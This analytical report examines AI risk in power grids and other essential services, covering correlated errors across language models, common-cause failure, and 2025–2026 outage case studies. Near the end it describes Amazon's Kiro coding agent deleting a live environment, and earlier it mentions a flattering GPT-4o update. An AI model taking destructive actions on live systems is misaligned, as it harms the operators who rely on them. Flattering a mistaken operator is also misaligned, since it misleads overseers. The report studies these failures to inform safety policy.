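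Even nuclear plants can have hidden dependencies. During the 2003 blackout, Ontario's reactors shut down or reduced power safely, but Pickering's emergency coolant injection pumps ran on ordinary station power, which comes from the reactors and the grid. When both were lost, the pumps were unavailable for five and a half hours. The Task Force reported that other backups remained and that the public was not in danger. A safety review of an AI controller should check for such dependencies, including shared power supplies, clocks and data networks as well as shared sensors.

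### Why people miss the failures of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" why a person is often a poor backup for a machine. Designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle the rest. The operator has to watch a system that almost never fails, but people struggle to pay close attention for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Operators also lose skills they rarely use, yet they have to take over when conditions are abnormal and the work is hardest.

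Bainbridge also pointed out that when a computer decides using more information than a person can handle in the time available, the person can't check the decision by reworking it. They can judge only whether it looks acceptable. This applies directly to AI advice. A dispatcher can easily reject a plan to send ten times the usual power down a line, but the plan in the ice storm and the one that put 1,200 megawatts on three lines both looked reasonable.

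In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did simulated flying tasks with or without a computer aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without it, although both groups had accurate instruments. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers with several tasks caught about a third of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. An AI system that has worked steadily for years may therefore make its operators less watchful.

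These volunteers had far less at stake than professional operators. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, questioned in 2020 whether such results apply to complex workplaces. Laboratory work predicts that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at handling its failures. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find this trade-off in evidence from realistic settings. Training, teamwork and several sources of information may protect professionals in ways that a simple experiment leaves out.

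FirstEnergy's control room had few of these protections. Its operators had no simulator training for emergencies, kept separate handwritten logs and rarely shared what callers had told them. Gazos and colleagues use a concept from safety engineering that helps explain the result. Every controller, human or automatic, needs a model of the process it controls. In the operators' mental model, it was a normal afternoon, and they dismissed the phone calls that didn't fit.

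A utility can make such mistakes less likely. The alarm system, or the AI system that replaces it, can send a signal every few seconds to show that it is running, and a separate device can sound an alarm if the signal stops. This doesn't detect bad advice, and the model in the ice storm would have kept sending the signal while giving dangerous recommendations. Instructors can also give dispatchers wrong AI advice during simulator training, so that they don't encounter it for the first time in real operations.

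### Deaths and costs

Past blackouts have caused more than 50 deaths by some counts, but the number depends heavily on the method. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review of the medical evidence, cites a study that attributed about 90 extra deaths in New York City to the 2003 blackout, an increase of 28%. The review lists possible reasons, including slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and lifts that stopped working. The Task Force gave estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the blackout's total cost in the United States.

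Officials counted eight deaths from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, half of them linked to fires or fumes from substitute sources of light, heat or power. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared all recorded deaths with the number expected from 2010 to 2024 data. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. They found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. Some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had made a similar estimate of 147 extra deaths in Spain, but with a range from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more.

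| Blackout | Deaths | Estimated cost | More than 50 deaths? | More than $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | About 90 extra in New York City | $4–10 billion in the US | Yes, by statistical estimate | Yes, counting all costs |
| Texas, 2021 | 246, from the storm as a whole | $80–130 billion | Yes, if most were due to the outage | Yes, counting all costs |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 8 reported; about 167 extra in Spain over three days | €1.6 billion in Spain, according to the employers' association CEOE | Only by statistical estimate | Yes, counting all costs |

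SB 53 counts property damage, while these totals also include costs such as lost production, so a blackout could cost the economy several billion dollars without meeting the law's financial threshold. The casualty threshold also includes serious injuries, which these death counts leave out. But the 167 deaths from the blackout in Spain are a statistical estimate, and nobody can name the people who died because of it, so a regulator would have to decide whether such an estimate is enough. None of the three events reached the threshold of thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

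The ice storm's 60 deaths are plausible for a large city. A city of three million normally has about 75 deaths a day, or 300 in four days, so 60 more would be an increase of 20%. That is below the 28% estimated for New York's 2003 blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite an increase of about 11% over three days after a typhoon cut power in Tokyo in 2019. They estimated an increase of only 2.4% for Spain, where the blackout lasted about ten hours in mild weather. The number of deaths also depends on residents' health. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, a study of Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma, found that residents who lost power were roughly 25% more likely to die within a week.

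AI errors could make blackouts more frequent or more widespread, though a blackout of a given length would be no deadlier. They could also make the early warning signs harder to recognise. FirstEnergy's operators had no answer when a neighbouring utility phoned about a line, and not having one might have made them suspicious. An AI assistant working from stale data could have given them a detailed and convincing explanation of why the caller was wrong.

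Past losses are also a poor guide to the worst case. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn against inferring future AI risks only from past events. They propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible disasters while a separate group of insurance underwriters independently estimates how likely and how costly each would be. This keeps the people who invent a disaster from also setting its probability. For the ice storm, the underwriters would need to know how often several lines ice over together, how much reserve the utility keeps in winter, and how many homes have no heating without electricity. Utilities already have much of this information. It is harder to estimate how often the model gives dangerous advice when its sensors freeze, and the utility and the developer would probably have to test this together.

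## When many operators depend on the same model

A blackout that starts with one utility's AI model is mainly that utility's problem, but a fault in a model that fifty utilities use could affect all of them at once. Such a shared fault is also the most likely way for an ordinary accident to qualify under the risk lists as worded. The case for involving frontier developers is therefore strongest if models fail at many operators at the same time.

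Neighbouring utilities normally send each other spare power when they run short. Suppose ten of them each use a model that badly underestimates demand on 1% of winter mornings. If the errors are independent, three or more utilities will run short together on about one winter morning in 8,800. If all ten use one model that makes the same error everywhere, they will all run short together on one winter morning in 100. The average number of utilities running short is the same in both cases, but when the shared model fails, none of the ten has power to spare for the others.

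### The beta-factor model

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one shared fault, rather than a cascade, disables several supposedly independent components. The usual way to estimate it is the beta-factor model, which dates from 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain, it splits a unit's failure rate λ into an independent part and a shared part:

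λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the share of failures that hit all the redundant units together.

Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails to start once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of each pump's failures are shared with the other (β = 0.1), both fail together about once in 10,000 demands. A third pump would cut the chance of all the pumps failing independently from less than one in a million to less than one in a billion per demand, but shared failures would still disable all three about once in 10,000 demands.

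The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety equipment, has a checklist for estimating β that gives values of 0.5% to 5% for the logic in a safety system and 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. In real equipment, β can be higher. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, where the industry's handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. Some installations had no common-cause failures in a given equipment group while others had many, so local conditions matter.

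Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the common feature that exposes several units to it. If the ice storm accident happened at several utilities, the root cause would be the model's tendency to read a frozen value as spare capacity, and the coupling factor would be the use of that model in all their control rooms. The developer could remove the root cause by correcting the model. The utilities could try to remove the coupling factor by using different models, but this works only if those models make different mistakes.

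### Different models, similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. For each pair, they looked only at questions both models got wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

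Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the pattern also appears when there are only two possible answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better, using 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong on the same pairs 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

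If two models are each wrong in 8% of cases, independent errors would coincide in 0.64% of cases, and 7.7 times that is about 4.9%. The second model would then share about six in ten of the first model's errors. That corresponds to a β of about 0.6, six times the highest value in the IEC checklist. Judging written responses is very different from running a grid, so 0.6 isn't a suitable value for a utility's safety calculation. But the result does show that a company can't assume two models' errors are independent just because it bought them from different developers.

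Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, the group carries about as much information as this many independent models:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while the expected number for independent models was less than one.

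Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because the count is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

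These results depend on what researchers treat as independent. Two models can both get a question wrong simply because it is hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed leaderboard data like Kim's and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, this method treats the question as hard, and the blind spot does not show up in the result. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors looked unrelated, and the correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models. Hossain and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring difficulty with a separate group of weaker models. On the same kind of test as before,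 this left the correlation among the frontier models almost unchanged.

For a utility, the dispute affects the remedy more than the danger. If frozen sensors are hard for every model, utilities that rely on AI will make mistakes together whichever model they buy. If the models share a flaw from training, buying one trained differently could help.

### A second model as a check

A utility could ask a second model to review each recommendation before a dispatcher sees it. The review fails whenever the second model would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader marked wrong answers as correct when it shared the error, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

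Long before language models, software engineers hoped that programs written independently would also fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-interception program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

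One geometry mistake accounted for much of the overlap. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger if the points lie almost in a straight line. Agents made this mistake in all three programming languages, so a reviewer who saw two programs agree would have been wrongly reassured.

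Majority voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes, from an average of 387 per million inputs to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

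Choosing models for their differences helps slightly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the responses of 38 models by compressing them, since texts with a similar structure compress better together. Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers in majority votes than other equally capable groups. Hossain and colleagues made errors more independent by mixing frontier models with weaker ones, but on one test the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models voting alone.

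A check that works by a different method is more promising. *Theoria* (2026) compared a system that checks an argument step by step with two models that judge whole solutions. At least one of the three was wrong on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only two of those. On a grid, a conventional power-flow calculation, like the one Afrin and Ardakanian used to correct neural networks, could serve as this kind of check. It doesn't share a language model's characteristic errors, though it may use data from the same frozen sensors.

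### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers worldwide that ran Falcon, its software for detecting intruders. AI did not cause the resulting outage, but the case shows how quickly one supplier's mistake can reach many essential services.

The file contained new rules for spotting attacks. One rule used a 21st item of data, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing item, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Falcon runs in the core of Windows and loads at start-up, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because earlier rules had never used the 21st item, and the program that checked new files also had an error.

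CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and banks, broadcasters and some emergency call centres lost their systems. Parametrix, a cloud outage insurer, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. There was no known major power cut.

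Some customers had set Falcon to stay on an older version so that others would find any faults first. That setting applied to the program but not to the rule files, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike now releases the files in stages, starting with its own computers, and lets customers choose when to accept them. Microsoft has also required security companies in its Windows partner programme to release updates gradually. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1% of the machines and then stopped, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

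Staged release works well against faults that appear within minutes, but less well against brittleness. For example, a new model version released in June that misread frozen sensors could pass every stage and be in every control room before the first ice storm. To catch such a fault, the developer would also need to replay past emergencies at each stage.

### What operators share

Utilities that choose different AI products may still depend on the same companies and data.

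| What operators share | How a fault could reach many of them | What could contain it |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Control rooms get the same bad advice in the same conditions | Separate limits at each site |
| Model updates | A new version behaves differently from the one that utilities tested | Fixed versions and staged release |
| A cloud host | Several models stop answering at once | A local copy, or staff who can work without AI |
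| Vendor software | A faulty connection feeds a good model the wrong data | Tests with each site's own data |
| Training data | Models from different developers have the same gap | Checks against local records |

A model can change without any action by the utility. Developers often let customers choose a dated version, but they eventually retire old versions, and a vendor may switch its product to a new one without telling users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of release because it made ChatGPT too flattering. The company said its tests before release had looked good. A flattering assistant in a control room might agree with a dispatcher who had misread a screen, and this could happen at every utility that had received the update.

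Narrow models also have shared dependencies. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and GenCast were all trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European forecasting centre ECMWF. If ERA5 misrepresents a type of local cold spell, all three could inherit the error. This matters for the debate over frontier risk lists because most of the AI that utilities use today is narrow. A duty that covered only frontier models would not apply to a specialist vendor whose forecasting tool ran in a hundred control rooms.

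There seems to be no public count of how many utilities depend on each AI supplier. Across all industries, the market is concentrated. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held more than 60% of the world cloud infrastructure market. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated late that year that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. Both estimates are about a year old, and neither is specific to control rooms. A count of each supplier's customers could also mislead, since a fault at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, could do more harm than the same fault at thirty small utilities.

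Robert Kolasky pointed out in HSToday that the cloud providers in turn rely on shared fibre networks, chip factories, cooling and water. He wanted the government and industry to map these dependencies before a failure revealed them. Operators would struggle to do this themselves. The tools for listing an AI system's components are still immature, according to the August 2026 review by Thapa and colleagues, so an operator may not know that two of its products use the same model.

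The same review describes shared models as a "common-mode exposure", in which one compromised model, library or update channel could affect many operators at once. It adds that such failures could spread at the speed of software, leaving people less time to respond than in a physical breakdown. But Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on this spread "comparatively sparse" and say that such failures are hard to observe. Of the 226 sources they analysed, 157 dealt with new abilities to attack or defend systems and only 23 with failures spreading between systems. Their review supports taking the danger seriously but can't show how large it is.

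### What could keep failures apart

Two utilities that use the same model usually give it different instructions, connect it to different sensors and let it take different actions. Santee Cooper's weather model, for example, will account for the utility's own two lakes. A fault that depends on one of these details will affect only that utility, which may be why Hauge and colleagues found such large differences between installations with similar equipment.

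The conditions that expose a fault may also be local. A model that misreads frozen sensors does no harm where nothing has frozen, so that error would affect several utilities at once only if the same storm hit them. But those utilities are often neighbours that would otherwise send each other help. A bad update or a cloud outage, however, can affect utilities that are far apart.

An error that a shared model makes consistently would appear in every control room at once. Copies of the same model can also make errors that vary from run to run, and these would tend to affect utilities at different times.

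Slow adoption gives utilities more time to find such errors. Thapa and colleagues describe long procurement cycles, layers of approval and a cautious culture. They count this as a weakness because it delays defences against attackers, but it also makes utilities unlikely to install the same new model in the same month. Once the model is in place, though, updates can take much less time to arrive than the original purchase took.

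Fallback modes may be the most useful protection. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has limited permissions, a person approves important actions, and operators can return to an earlier version. A utility that can run on yesterday's schedule and conventional software could keep operating through a failure that disabled its AI. The fallback must also be independent, because it offers little protection if it runs on the same cloud service as the AI.

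Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that the common objections to sharing a model fail and that the remaining ones are not decisive. They focus on decisions such as hiring and lending, where the main worry is that one algorithm could reject the same person everywhere. Power grids differ because each one depends on its neighbours working properly. Sharing a model still has an advantage for infrastructure, because a developer that finds a fault can correct it for every customer at once.

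### How to measure shared failures

All these protections should lower β, but nobody knows by how much. A regulator or an industry body could find out by testing the complete systems that utilities run, including their data filters and fallback rules. Testers would replay the same difficult cases at each utility, with frozen sensors, missing data, record cold and unusual outages. They would count the dangerous recommendations that got past the local safeguards.

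A test of 3,000 cases would be enough to reveal a β as high as 0.6. Suppose two utilities each fail on 1% of the cases, or 30 each. They would share about 18 failures if β were 0.6, about 3 if it were 0.1, and an average of 0.3 if their failures were independent. Distinguishing a β of 0.1 from independence would take more cases or more utilities.

Testers would learn most by comparing pairs of utilities that share a model with pairs that don't. Both kinds of pair face the same difficult cases, so any extra overlap in errors between utilities with the same model would come from sharing it. Testers should also give the cases to dispatchers working without AI, since people may also mishandle a storm that every model mishandles. To estimate risk from the results, the regulator would need to know which utilities share a model, version and cloud host, and how much electricity demand depends on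 each. New York's inventory could supply part of this if utilities list the underlying model and version as well as the product's name.

Operators could handle most of these accidents one site at a time if sharing a model added little overlap between failures at different sites. If it added a lot, the developer would have to be involved, because none of the utilities could correct the model.

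## What the incident record shows

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a deployed AI system causing a failure in power, water or industrial control. The clearest recent AI failures in essential services stopped robotaxis and a cloud tool, with no known deaths. In November 2026, outages hit US air travel, email and banking within about a week, and many people suspected AI. The evidence suggests that AI did not cause the air travel and email outages, and it has not been shown to have contributed to the bank failures.

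| AI's part | Case | What happened | How certain is AI's part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It controlled equipment | Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025 | Robotaxis stalled at dark traffic lights during a power cut | Waymo confirmed it |
| It controlled equipment | Apollo Go, Wuhan, 2026 | Robotaxis stopped in traffic across the city | Police blamed a system malfunction, but the faulty part is unclear |
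| It advised a person | Epic's sepsis model, US hospitals | The model missed two-thirds of cases | The errors are confirmed, the harm to patients is not |
| It made a change | Amazon's cloud service, December 2025 | A coding agent reportedly deleted a live environment | Amazon accepts that the tool was involved but blames a person's settings |
| It found flaws that people repaired badly | US banks and the National Security Agency, November 2026 | Several services failed | Unproven |
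| People suspected it | US air traffic control, November 2026 | A flood of data led to a nationwide ground stop | Officials ruled it out, and the evidence supports them |
| People suspected it | Microsoft, November 2026 | Email and office services failed | Microsoft denies it and gives another cause |

Most AI in infrastructure is advisory, yet the table has no advisory case from a power grid or a transport network. When a person accepts a bad recommendation, investigators may record the accident as that person's mistake.

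### The ground stop of November 13

On November 13, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration halted nearly all departures in the United States at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and let them resume at 8:15 p.m. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since September 11, 2001, according to the Associated Press's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely. The failure behind the stop disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times's *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

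Suspicion fell on AI because three days earlier the FAA had extended an AI-based system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to the whole country. According to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), a team near Washington uses SMART to predict congestion from flight schedules, weather forecasts and hundreds of other data streams. SMART's role is advisory, since the team sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to air traffic controllers to consider.

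Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that evening that there was "no possible way" SMART had affected events. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reported that Duffy ruled it out because SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the main systems controllers use to track aircraft. Air Space Intelligence, the start-up that designed SMART, also denied any link. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said only that investigators had found no evidence of a cyberattack or interference by AI.

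The evidence since then supports Duffy, although his certainty was premature because he spoke before anyone had established the cause. Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) set out the FAA's first detailed account, which was that a flood of data had destabilised old equipment. About 1,000 connection attempts hit the telecommunications network every four to five seconds and disrupted radar feeds and radio links at 17 of the 22 centres that manage traffic between airports. Investigators traced the excess data to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a new router. The network recovered when L3Harris blocked both sites.

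CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that a network update had caused a reboot, a crash and the outage. This account is mostly compatible with the FAA's, because the FAA described what overloaded the network and the sources described what triggered the failure. The next day, Duffy also connected the failure to L3Harris's work on old equipment, according to Berger and Rose (2026), in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*. Later testimony has not supported the claim that there was a reboot.

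By early December, the people involved had offered several explanations:

| Who | Explanation | Where the blame mainly falls |
|---|---|---|
| Sources who spoke to CBS News | A network update caused a reboot and a crash | Whoever made the update |
| The FAA, November 15 | Data from two sites flooded an ageing network | Old equipment |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, owner of the router's maker | The device worked as the installer had configured it | L3Harris |
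| L3Harris, November 30 | Two types of router were incompatible, and a switch from copper to fibre made this worse | The equipment, which needs new software |
| FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford, December 1 | A technician forced through an installation on a faulty fibre line | The installation |
| Duffy, December 2 | L3Harris misconfigured the router and monitored the network poorly | L3Harris, and the FAA's oversight of it |

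Several of these explanations could be true at once. Bedford testified that technicians had tried and failed to install the router in October. On November 13 a technician who didn't know that the main fibre line had a fault tried again and eventually forced the installation through. That set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line. An incompatibility between routers could explain why the messages multiplied, and poor monitoring could explain why finding the source took hours.

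Most of the speakers also have something to gain from their version. L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise could lose business if investigators blame them. Duffy, who nearly doubled his request for FAA funding to $50 billion after the outage, benefits from an explanation that stresses old equipment. An independent finding may come from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, whom the department has asked to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring. L3Harris welcomed the investigation and disputed Duffy's claim that it had failed to provide test logs, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

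These interests make the case against SMART even weaker. L3Harris had a strong motive to point to another company's new system, but it blamed routers instead. The accident can also be explained without AI. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, one of L3Harris's predecessors, delayed 820 flights in 2009. Nobody has publicly suggested that an AI tool configured the router in El Dorado. If one did, the ground stop would belong with the cases in which AI made a change.

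Clearing SMART of this failure does not show that it is reliable. House Democrats had asked the Government Accountability Office in October to audit it, worrying that it might interfere with controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information. Twenty-four of them wrote to the FAA on November 24 that they had seen no substantive proof that the agency had validated the system before the national rollout. They also asked how air traffic control would cope if SMART went down, and raised reports of retaliation against staff who had questioned the pace of the rollout (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*).

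The FAA's published results are encouraging but limited. Ryan reported the agency's count that SMART contributed to new routes for 180 flights in its first seven weeks. On average, those flights were 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. Even if SMART made no serious error on any of them, its error rate could still be as high as about one in 60, at 95% confidence. Because one office now serves all 22 centres, a bad forecast could affect many of them in the same hour, much like a fault in a model that many utilities share. Controllers still keep aircraft apart, so the likely result would be delays and wasted fuel.

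### Microsoft's outage

The day before the ground stop, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed for about 24 hours. Microsoft insisted that AI had not caused the outage, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Within days, ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) reported that an executive had described three main issues behind it. Microsoft then gave a formal account on November 20.

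Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the incident to a latent defect in the version of Windows that runs its hosted email service. The defect surfaced when planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from Teams had moved onto the email system's gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says the system would normally have coped with all three conditions at once. Because of the defect, servers stopped responding under the load, and the service automatically moved their traffic elsewhere.

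Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, adds that the defect had gone unnoticed for months and that a system meant to contain such failures did not work. The outage resembles the 2003 blackout, in which power from each failed line overloaded others.

Microsoft's explanation is more convincing than a bare denial because it is specific and accounts for the timing. Its weakness is that the company investigated its own product. Officials also saw no connection between this outage and the ground stop, according to *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026).

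### The banks, the NSA and the rush to patch

The following week, outages affected Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. A new theory then emerged that AI models had found so many security flaws that technical staff were installing software patches too quickly to test them, and that some of the patches had broken the systems they were meant to protect.

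The most direct public support comes from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who told Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*) that botched patches were linked to the outages at both the NSA and the banks. The Washington Sun had reported that bank chief executives and the NSA told Congress much the same.

*Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026), from the little-known fact-checking site Crosscheck, challenged that report. Crosscheck found that the claim rested on three anonymous sources and that official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it. It rated the claim about what Congress heard misleading and the wider theory that AI-driven patching caused the outages unproven.

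Warner's office may know more than it can publish, since the committee oversees the NSA. But its statement and the newspaper's sources may also come from the same briefing, in which case they count as one piece of evidence. The theory does not explain the whole series, because the FAA's contractor was replacing copper with fibre, not repairing a security flaw.

It is at least plausible that a surge in software patches contributed to the banks' outages. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reported that Microsoft had addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. A source at one major bank said it was rushing to deal with the many patches. According to Forlini's account of an earlier CNBC report, Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to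 repair flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

More patches would cause more outages even if staff tested each one as carefully as before. If one change in 1,000 causes an outage, a bank that makes 60 changes a month has about a 6% chance of at least one outage that month. With 1,200 changes, the chance is about 70%. Shorter tests would raise the chance further.

This arithmetic can't show what broke a particular bank's systems. Linking an outage to AI would require evidence that staff had installed a patch just before it, that the patch caused it, and that AI had found the flaw the patch fixed. Blaming the rush as well would require evidence that the bank skipped a test that would have caught the problem. The banks hold these records. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, made inquiries after the outages, but neither the banks nor the regulator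 seems to have published an account as detailed as Microsoft's.

Other statements by officials neither confirm the theory nor rule it out. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching sometimes caused short-term disruption, but he didn't link it to a named outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that nothing so far indicated the outages were related. His statement is compatible with the theory, since three banks could each have mishandled a different patch.

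Some of the clustering may have been chance. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes a New York magazine column that called it a "lumpy coincidence". If large outages happened independently at an average of one a week, five or more would fall in the same calendar week about once every five years. Reporters also pay more attention to small outages after a big one, which makes a cluster look larger than it is.

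Specialists disagree about whether outages from patching are a failure. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that AI can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the repair will break, and that the person approving the patch doesn't see this either. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall.

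The better policy depends on which patches can wait. Of about 100,000 vulnerabilities that companies and researchers disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. A bank that could identify the exploited ones in advance could install those few patches quickly and test the rest properly. It can't do so reliably, because attackers may later exploit a flaw that nobody has exploited yet.

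Even if the theory is right, most of these outages would not be AI malfunctions under the draft definition. A model that finds a real flaw has done its task correctly, and the mistake lies in the patch or in the decision to install it untested. An outage would count if AI had written the faulty patch or wrongly advised that it was safe to install. A risk category limited to AI errors would therefore miss disruptions to essential services that AI may already be causing by correctly finding flaws and giving people more changes than they can check.

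### Amazon's coding agent

The clearest reported case of an agent making a damaging change comes from Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a live system in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI error. An engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption was limited to one region and to the service customers use to track their cloud spending, and did not affect computing, storage or databases. Amazon also added safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gains access to live systems.

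Amazon is right that the permissions mattered, because narrower ones would have stopped the deletion, but a more cautious decision by the agent would have prevented it too. Both were necessary causes, and calling the accident "user error" identifies only the one that the customer or employee controls. Amazon has a commercial interest in that label because it sells Kiro to other companies.

The distinction matters to other companies that use the tool. If the only fault was one engineer's permissions, they only need to check their own. If the agent tends to choose deletion when a smaller repair would do, they all need to know, and Amazon is best placed to correct that tendency. An investigator could distinguish the two by giving the same task to the agent many times, and to a group of engineers with the same permissions, and counting how often each deletes the environment.

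By the draft definition, the agent's action was wrong for its task and came from a good-faith request. The interruption was too small to count as a serious failure of critical infrastructure, so it is better described as a warning. The same action could have been much worse on a system that schedules a city's water pumps.

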